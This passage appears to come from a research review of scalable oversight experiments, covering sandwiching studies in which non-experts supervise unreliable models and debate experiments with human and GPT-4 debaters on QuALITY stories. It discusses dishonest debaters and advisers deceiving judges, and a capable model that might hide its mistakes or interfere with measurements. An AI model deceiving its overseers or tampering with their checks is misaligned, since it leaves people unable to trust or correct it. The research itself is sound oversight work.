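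A current model also can't serve as the uninformed judge on GPQA Diamond, but it can on QuALITY if it hasn't memorized the story, which is one reason researchers may keep using the older set. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), both debaters read the QuALITY text and a model judge saw only the transcript. Other researchers now use QuALITY to study how models can absorb documents, as in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026). As models get better at this, researchers can less safely assume that a published story is new to them. Unpublished stories would solve the problem. Pang's team spent about US$9 on each question they kept, including the checks by hurried and patient readers, but anyone building a new set would also have to pay for the stories.

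## Can non-experts judge better with help from an unreliable assistant?

A judge who can't answer a question alone may be able to answer it with help from a model, even one that is often wrong. Sandwiching experiments test this. In the first of them, people who chatted with an unreliable model gave better answers than either people or the model did alone. A later team gave people similar help on questions they knew less about, and found that these people would have done slightly better by just accepting the model's answers.

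### The sandwiching design

When Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, her main example was medical advice. GPT-3's training data included far more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated findings and uninformed discussion from the web. Because the model was trained to continue text, it might answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user would, even if it could do better. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

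Her design places the model between two groups. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the necessary knowledge or skill. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. The experts can do the task and recognise good work. For example, people who can't program might try to get a model to write code as good as it would write with guidance from software engineers. The non-experts can question the model, retrain it or use other models as assistants, but they can't get any help from the experts, including from anything the experts have already written.

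Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts examine the results only after that, and compare them with what the model does under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method of supervision and start again, until they can say whether any method of that kind works and how harmful its failures are.

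The experts stay out of the inner loop because people supervising a superhuman model would have no experts to ask. They still have to judge the results, because otherwise a method that only made bad answers look better to the non-experts would count as a success. The eventual goal is a method reliable enough that non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

Bowman's team relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model and could not retrain or inspect it, so the experiment measured how well a person and a model answered together. The researchers also replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions with known answers. They argued that success would still be important, because developers could probably use the answers to improve the model. But an answer key doesn't show how well an expert would have done with the same model, and many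 tasks that need supervision, such as giving advice, have no single right answer.

### Chatting with a model that is often wrong

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic had used RLHF to make it helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task and paid them at least US$20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Because the unassisted questions came second, any benefit from practice would have made the model's help look less useful.

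For the QuALITY questions, the model received the whole story and the person had five minutes. The instructions warned that the assistant alone would get fewer than three-quarters of the answers right. The exam questions from MMLU had no time limit. After leaving out one person from each group, the researchers reported these scores:

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
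| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, in its best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or careful readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a reward model scored highest. A person with the model beat that score by about ten points on both tasks. Voting had hardly helped unaided people on the stories, but it added nine points when they had the model, which suggests that their mistakes now overlapped less.

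Participants worked hard to check the model's answers. On the exam questions, they exchanged an average of 10.9 messages with the model and reset the conversation twice. Resetting helped because it cleared the earlier messages, and the model tended to defend mistakes it had already made. Participants learned to trust it on isolated facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also found it helpful to ask for facts and definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them.

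One question described a deed that allowed only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and asked what kind of legal restriction this was. A participant asked the model to define several of the options, then asked which of them fitted the restriction. After a reset, the participant asked the whole question. The model correctly answered "negative covenant" both times. Other participants turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each, and looked for contradictions.

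With the stories, they could check the model's claims against the text by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it, or by looking for a distinctive term the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun". This worked better for facts than for interpretation, where the model was more likely to invent things.

Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reveal an error it makes consistently. One participant asked in separate conversations about a 1939 experiment on leadership. The model answered that neither authoritarian nor laissez-faire leaders had got the most work out of people, and the participant chose "democratic" when the right answer was "authoritarian".

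Help from the model also raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. These higher averages are close to their actual accuracy, but the confidence assigned to their combined votes was much too high. It reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the exam questions and 89 of the story questions, yet the votes on those questions were right only 81% and 88% of the time, respectively. The formula for combining votes multiplied the four people's confidence as if they had judged independently, even though all of them had consulted the same model. A supervisor who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of these errors.

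Other features of the experiment make its results look better than they might be in practice. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Someone supervising a superhuman model would not get this feedback. Participants improved by only 0.7 points between the first and second half of the assisted questions, but they may have learned the most useful lessons early. Also, the model was scored on the full question sets and the participants on samples of 100, so an easy sample could account for a few points of the gap.

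Including the two excluded people would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, still well below the assisted scores. The more serious problem is that the published results don't show how the model's help affected these two people's answers. They already knew more than the model could tell them, so following its advice could have lowered their accuracy the most.

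### Would people do better to accept the model's answers?

Somebody who always accepts a model's answer is as accurate as the model, with no effort. If a method of supervision can't beat that accuracy, the person's judgment adds nothing to it. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether simple methods would beat it when people had little knowledge of their own.

Both experiments used two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. On its own, the model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

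In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and then answered again. Each question typically took about seven minutes, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. The instructions included strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking separate true-or-false questions and restarting the conversation often. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% that participants would have scored by accepting the model's answers.

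Participants could sometimes recognise the model's mistakes. They moved towards its answer less when it was wrong, and they reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model's replies during the conversation supported the right answer. In another 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in its replies or worked out the answer from several of them. But the overall score of 71% implies that participants also went wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's direct answer was right, so they would have scored higher by always accepting that answer.

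Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments from the model, one for each option. They scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. They did noticeably better than the rest when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if a model that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. The offer made no difference to their answers, and nobody earned the bonus.

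People may have needed more than seven minutes and access to outside sources, so the second experiment provided both. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork and paid them US$17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated the probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without using AI systems, before giving their final probabilities.

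Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. One question was which Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was best. The first step on the list was to look up the different words the two options used for "cry".

Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse, perhaps because the list distracted them from better ideas of their own. This difference disappeared among the other 39, whom the researchers paid an extra US$15 for each right answer.

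The research also raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. This happened even among those who earned more for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements, so someone who confirms four of them and overlooks the false one will become more confident in the wrong answer.

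Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any answer from an AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Reading GPT-4's answer first seems to have moved both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's accuracy, but ten people are too few to settle much, and the experimenters had not assigned them at random.

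The team then tried to use the two best researchers' work to train a better model, which is closer to what Cotra had in mind. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two had investigated questions, then had it produce similar investigations of new ones. Its answers were no more accurate than when they simply asked it the questions.

### Why the two papers disagree

To find out why Bowman's participants had done so well, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed their conversations. On the exam questions, participants wrote an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they didn't. In a second set of data from the same team, the gap was wider, at 3.6 and 5.8. This is the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer,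 and otherwise accepted the model's.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also ask more about questions they find difficult. They could therefore be wrong more often after long conversations even if the questioning helped.

By a rough calculation, the simple rule could account for the whole result on MMLU. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%, as participants did on their own. If this person instead accepts the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model gets 57% of those right (its score when asked directly), they will score about 76%, almost exactly what participants scored with its help. The close match is partly luck, since the model would probably do worse on questions that people also find hard. But participants could have reached roughly this score without noticing any of the model's mistakes.

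In Recchia's first experiment, people knew too little for this rule to work. Even when they thought they were doing better than guessing, their unaided answers were right only 60% of the time. The model was right 75% of the time, so trusting their own view over the model's would usually have been a mistake.

The rule explains the results for the stories less convincingly, since the reanalysis found no relation there between conversation length and accuracy. With the stories, participants could catch an invented quotation by searching the text, even if they didn't know the answer. Recchia's first group had no source to search. The second could search the web, but a non-expert who finds a page about the law of evidence may not know whether it applies to the case in the question.

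So the two papers may not conflict. An unreliable assistant seems to help people who have knowledge it lacks, or who can check its claims against something they can trust and understand. Without either, they have little basis for deciding when to overrule it. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia's team cites, found a similar pattern in 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination tended to beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

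Feedback may also help explain the difference in results. Bowman's participants learned the right answer 100 times while working with the model, whereas Recchia's had to work out for themselves how much to trust theirs. No experiment has separated the effect of feedback from that of prior knowledge. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their negative results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general.

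### Helping people say what they want

In these experiments, the person had to recognise a right answer. Supervisors also have to tell a model what they want, which is difficult if they don't know what decisions the job involves. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to this problem. They studied people who ask an AI system to build a website, starting with a request as short as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".

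Their system breaks the project down into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, it asks the user to choose between or rank a few options, or to reply "don't care" or "don't know". Each answer can change the questions that follow. At the end, a model writes a product requirements document, which describes the website in detail. The score is the share of the user's true requirements that this document meets. To get the true requirements, the researchers had language models describe 37 real websites.

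| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Step-by-step choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 54% is the relative gain over ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a weak baseline, because conversation with that model did worse than asking the user nothing. Compared with Google's coding tool, which asked no questions, the gain was 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was under 4%.

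All the users in this table were simulated. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, acted as the non-expert and had the full list of requirements, and another model graded the documents. In a separate check, DeepSeek-R1 chose the same option as human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, so it was a fair imitation of a person who has the list. But someone who has never planned a website may have no opinion about many of the requirements.

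Zhou and colleagues tested only one real user, a hired non-expert who worked through ten projects with GPT-5. Encouragingly, the documents met more of the requirements as this person answered more questions. But they don't report how well the same person would have done through ordinary conversation, and one person can't show how much users differ.

The team also trained the model that asks the questions, which Bowman's experiment didn't do. Penalising it whenever a simulated user replied "don't care" raised its average score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward for matching the true requirements raised the score to 55.9%. So feedback from the non-expert alone improved the score very slightly, and most of the gain came from information that a real supervisor wouldn't have.

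### When the model knows more than the experts

Sandwiching requires experts who are more reliable than the model, and they are already hard to find for specialist questions like those in GPQA Diamond. Researchers could keep using older models, but those may make cruder mistakes and argue for them less persuasively than the models people need to supervise.

If the model is more accurate than the experts, scoring answers against the experts' answers can also reward the wrong method. Suppose the experts are right about 90% of the questions. A method that always led people to the truth would score only 90%, while one that always led them to the experts' answers, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

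Cotra thought researchers could do most of the work before models surpass the best experts. She argued that if a method lets people of very different abilities supervise a model in several fields, there is no particular reason for it to stop working once the model goes from slightly worse than those experts to slightly better.

The simple rule that Recchia and colleagues describe, answering what you know and accepting the model's answer for the rest, is a counterexample. It works well while you know the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong. As the model improves, it gets those questions right too, and the gain shrinks to nothing. If the model is right 95% of the time and you can't answer any of the questions it gets wrong, the rule leaves all its errors in place. An experiment with a weaker model would not have revealed this. Looking for contradictions could fail in a similar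 way, because a more capable model may make mistakes that are consistent with each other or may hide them deliberately.

Researchers therefore need to find out whether a method works and why. They could repeat an experiment with stronger models and harder questions to see whether people still do better than they would by accepting every answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had done better than by consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

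Confirmation bias may also get worse as models improve, since a supervisor has good reason to expect a very accurate model to be right. Recchia and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the supervisor never sees the model's answer. For example, people deciding whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals can guess what it would claim.

Researchers can check a model in some ways without experts who know the answer. Cotra suggested giving laypeople and experts the same assistance and seeing whether they train equally good models. In her example, ordinary people and hedge fund analysts would each train a model to pick stocks. If the method makes up for missing expertise, the two models should behave alike, although they might also share the same faults. Researchers could also compare the model's choices with the stocks that rose over the following year. This second check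 suits forecasts, but it comes too late for decisions that do irreversible harm, and Cotra warned that a sufficiently capable model might interfere with the measurements.

Specialists may also be able to rule out wrong answers when none of them can supply the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops this idea for problems that cross several narrow fields. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be sure it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If a model picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, it presumably picks each of the other two wrong options about as often, so it is wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody needs to know the right answers to make this estimate. But if specialists mostly rule out the options that are easiest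 to reject, a good model will avoid those too, and the estimate will overstate its accuracy.

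## Do human-written debates help a judge who has not read the source?

In the sandwiching experiments, people had to find the model's mistakes themselves, and they often couldn't. In a debate, a second expert has a reason to point out those mistakes, and the judge only has to decide which expert has the better case. Researchers first tested this on QuALITY stories with people as the experts. In two experiments, judges who could skim a story gained nothing from reading arguments about it. In a third, judges who could not open the story did better when two people debated than when one person advised them.

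### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The agent that the judge decides said the most useful true things wins, and the other loses. Developers would train the agents by having them play against each other, which is how the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the agents could answer questions without debating, because they would have learned to give answers that survive a debate.

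Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but has to assess only one new claim at a time. Alice and Bob don't list everything that matters about the two places. If each always makes the best available reply, the debate follows the one line of argument that decides the question.

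Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require, to work out what debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. By itself, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one all-powerful agent gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can solve those in NP. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that the judge sides with her whatever reply y Bob makes. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question and H is the judge's decision. With perfect play and enough turns, debate lets the judge solve every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger than NP.

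For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks one that is wrong. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

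The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is true of the counting game, because a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to point to. Debates in ordinary language have no such guarantee. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were much better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

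Barnes and Christiano later found a way debate might fail. In their debates about physics, a dishonest debater could make a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. A judge may be unable to tell such an argument from an equally long honest one.

Irving and colleagues also proposed testing debate without a superhuman AI by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. The researchers assign one debater to tell the truth and the other to lie, although the original game lets both choose their answers. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy for a debater.

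In a first experiment, two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed six of its pixels between them. The judge, also a program, identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but picked the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. The team also built a website where people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found in informal games that lying was extremely difficult. In both games the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The same is true of quotations in the experiments with stories.

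### Quotations helped, but arguments did not

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers for their one-round study and had them read whole stories from QuALITY. Each writer argued for one of two answers to a question, in at most 500 characters, and added one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

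The 194 crowdworkers who acted as judges rotated through three conditions and never saw the same question twice. They had the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with both writers' quotations and arguments. Clicking a quotation took them to its place in the story. They had 90 seconds in every condition. The table below shows their accuracy by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

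| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised judges' accuracy by about 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish's team concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

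Lack of time to read the arguments probably doesn't explain this. Longer time limits made little difference in the pilot, and they helped most when judges had only the story.

In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate when they had arguments to read, whereas judges who read the quotations did better than those who didn't. Ignoring both arguments is reasonable when you know that one is false and can't tell which, but then the honest one can't help you.

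Judges were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for correct answers were not longer than arguments for incorrect ones.

The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out what was wrong with the false argument. Parrish and colleagues thought that debate might therefore need more than one round.

### Adding a reply

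Parrish and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to answer the existing arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying off some humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer had bounty hunters in place of the masters. The argument for the wrong answer was that the "masters" were probably bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed. In reply, a writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge could check this by searching the story, without understanding the plot.

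The 16 judges had the story, the quotations and five minutes for each judgment. In one condition they also had the arguments. They gave a first judgment after the opening round and a second after the replies, using a seven-point slider whose middle position meant that they abstained. At first they earned 15 cents for abstaining, and gained or lost 60 cents if they chose an answer with full confidence. Under this scheme, it paid to abstain when less than 60% sure. The researchers later changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain when less than 75% sure. These were the results for the second judgment:

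| Bonus scheme and material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Abstain below 60%, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Abstain below 75%, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Abstain below 75%, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scheme. The study had so few judges that it could have missed a small benefit, but the results don't suggest one. Under the first scheme, judges who read the arguments were confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often.

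Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies from 1 to 10, each type averaged above 7, and at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were supposed to answer. The questions may have been a bigger problem. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the wrong answer was only less good than the right one, so the honest writer had no outright lie to expose.

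### Judges who could not open the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters quoted. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They took turns as debaters and judges on different stories. As judges, they were non-experts only in that they had not read the story, and most had at least a year's experience of competitive debating.

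The judge first stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The debaters then wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so the dishonest one could not build a case around the honest one's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns writing. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions or demand evidence, revised the probabilities after each round, and decided when to stop. In a pilot without questions from the judge, debaters had repeated old arguments or stopped too soon, and judges had remained confused about basic points.

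For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser who had read the story. The team called this consultancy. The adviser defended one of the two answers, chosen at random, and so argued for the wrong one half of the time. Advisers could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the maximum amount of text per round was the same as in a debate. A dishonest adviser could not refuse to answer questions without making the judge suspicious.

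Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to 21 points, so the true benefit could be large or negligible. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

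### Scoring the judges

Michael's team did not want judges to guess or to prolong a debate for very little gain, so they gave each judge a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The best possible score is zero. Suppose a judge stops after three extra rounds and is 80% sure of one answer. If that answer is right, the score is log₂(0.8) − 0.15, or about −0.47. If it is wrong, the judge gave the right answer a probability of only 20%, and the score is log₂(0.2) − 0.15, or about −2.47. A judge who gives each answer 50% and asks for no extra rounds scores −1.

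Under this rule, judges do best by reporting what they believe. Before any penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is right 80% of the time will average −0.72 by reporting 80% confidence, but −0.92 by reporting 95%. Another round is worth the penalty if it helps even slightly. Going from a well-founded 90% to a well-founded 92% raises the expected score by about 0.07, while the extra round lowers it by 0.05. The researchers ranked judges by their average score but paid them by the hour.

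Judges scored an average of −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they questioned a single adviser. The consultancy judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start. Extra rounds explain only about 0.15 of the shortfall, so the rest must come from confident mistakes. For example, a judge who is always 95% sure but right only 75% of the time will average −1.14 before any penalty for extra rounds.

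Judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies, with an average gap of 11 points compared with 17. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

### Where judges went wrong

The researchers looked for the causes of every wrong judgment, about 25 in each condition. One mistake could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

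| Cause | Share of mistakes in consultancies | Share of mistakes in debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | Does not apply |
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
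| The question was faulty | 4% | 13% |

Dishonest advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. When a judge asked for evidence on the other side, the adviser could say that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask for longer versions of quotations, or for passages from parts of the story the adviser had not mentioned, hoping to find some by chance. In a debate, the honest debater has read the same story and can supply the missing passage.

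Michael's team thought many of the mistakes in debates were avoidable. A quarter came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, and another 8% came from judges who changed their minds and stopped immediately. Requiring one more round would prevent this. More skilled honest debaters would also use the evidence that the honest side had overlooked, though more skilled dishonest ones might find new ways to mislead. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them.

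Bowman, who worked on the study, was more cautious about further gains on these stories. He suggested in his slides for *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) that little easy improvement might be left after many months of intensive work.

### How secure is the ten-point difference?

The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, so the two were not assigned at random over the same period. Some participants also left or joined in between. By the time the researchers held regular feedback sessions, the participants were experienced at judging debates but still learning how to question a single adviser, which could have made debate look better than it was. On the other hand, some judges started the consultancies with months of experience with the stories and how people lied about them.

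Michael and colleagues checked for two of these problems. When they adjusted for differences in judges' skill, the result remained just significant (p = 0.049). Reusing some stories and questions could have made the sample less informative than its size suggests, but outcomes varied about as much within a story as they did overall. Neither check removes the effect of practice. Some judges were also members of the research team and knew what the study was meant to test, and every judge knew whether one person or two were arguing.

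### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

Michael described consultancy in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, as a stand-in for RLHF, in which one model tries to win a person's approval. It is deliberately pessimistic, because the adviser must defend a wrong answer half the time. A real assistant may be right much more often, and a person can then benefit from trusting it.

The study's figures show how much the share of dishonest advisers matters. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest advisers and 74% of the time overall, so assuming an even split, they were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If an adviser were instead honest and correct on 90% of questions, judges who reacted in the same way would be right about 85% of the time, which is no worse than in the debates. Judges who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Debate could still be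 better for finding the adviser's errors. Judges would catch 60% of them by questioning the adviser, but about 84% through debate if it worked equally well on those questions.

Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that chooses which answer to defend and is trained to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, even an adviser with bad intentions will earn more approval by choosing them. Roger also pointed out that ordinary consultancy is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so debate should nearly always beat it.

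One of the researchers on the debate experiment replied that they had fixed the odds at 50% to measure how much useful information each method gave the judge. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges could do well by deferring to it, and it would be harder to detect a difference between methods of supervision. A debate could also let debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues had intended, so the fairest test would compare Roger's adviser with that kind of debate.

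These are reasonable grounds for using the comparison to study how debate works, but they don't make it a good estimate of how much a developer would gain by replacing RLHF with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoided the problem by comparing debate with an adviser that did not have to argue for a false answer.

### Why the findings are compatible

Parrish's judges already had the story and quotations for both answers, and the arguments gave them no further help. Michael's judges depended on what other people chose to show them, and did better with two opposing experts than with one who might be lying. The experiments differed in several ways:

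| | Parrish, one round | Parrish, two rounds | Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Length of the debate | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | Until the judge stopped it |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Who argued | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| What debate had to beat | The story with both sides' quotations | The story with both sides' quotations | One adviser, honest half of the time |

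Michael and colleagues suspected that access to the story mattered, because judges who can search a text may pay little attention to what others write about it. Carro and colleagues explain the conflicting results the same way. A writer who knows that the debate will end after one reply can make a false claim at the last moment without having to answer for it, so the possibility of another round may also have given debaters more reason to be careful.

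The debaters' skill seems to have mattered. When Michael's team replaced the human debaters and advisers with GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's case, compared with 2.5 for people. A second expert is of little use if it doesn't notice or explain the first one's mistakes. But none of these studies varied skill, access and length separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

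The comparison condition matters most because it alone could explain how both findings are true. Suppose that judges who saw only the two debaters' quotations, without their arguments, would have been right 84% of the time. Debate would then have beaten a single adviser by ten points, as Michael's team found, even though the arguments contributed nothing, as Parrish's team found. Michael's team did not test judges on quotations alone. When their single adviser was dishonest, that adviser chose all the quotations, whereas in a debate the honest side always chose some. The advantage of debate could therefore come from the honest side's quotations, from the arguments, or from both.

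Judges saw less of the story in debates (3.5%) than in consultancies (5.8%), so the amount of evidence can't explain why they were more accurate in debates. Michael's team thought the arguments helped because a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. But two debaters with opposite aims may also choose more useful quotations than a single consultant would.

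Khan and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations, but they used models as both debaters and judges, and the judges could not see the story. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily in its own words than in words from the story. Khan's team kept the arguments in their main experiments because they thought people would find this format more natural.

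Human judges might need the arguments more than those models did. A quotation about a gold watch proves little to a judge who doesn't know why the character received it. An honest debater can explain why, but a dishonest one can give a misleading explanation. In Parrish's experiments, where judges could look up the context themselves, the help from honest debaters and the harm from dishonest ones seem to have roughly cancelled out.

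## Do the results hold with AI debaters, disputed topics and AI judges?

When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over a single adviser. Khan and colleagues later found a clear advantage for debate using models that argued better. Experiments on COVID-19 and other scientific topics have since found smaller gains for human judges. Most other recent studies also use models as judges, and these don't always respond to a debate as people do.

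### Better debaters on the same stories

Khan's debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Before each turn, the model drafted 16 arguments, and another copy picked the one a judge would probably find most persuasive. The single advisers chose their arguments in the same way and could write as many words as two debaters combined.

The team tried out 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The team ignored accuracy so that the selection would not depend on an answer key. After five weeks of practice, each judge received 47 questions about different QuALITY stories, with no feedback on their answers.

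Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Some judges could question the models after each round, while others only read a finished transcript. Debate beat the single adviser in both versions (p = 0.048 with questions and p = 0.001 without). Being able to ask questions did not make judges of debates more accurate, which is surprising because judges in Michael's pilot had stayed confused about basic points when they couldn't ask questions.

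Michael's judges had done about as well with GPT-4 as the adviser, so the improvement was in the debates, where accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. The two teams used different judges and questions, so better arguments may not explain all of the gain. When Khan's judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the honest debater had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations.

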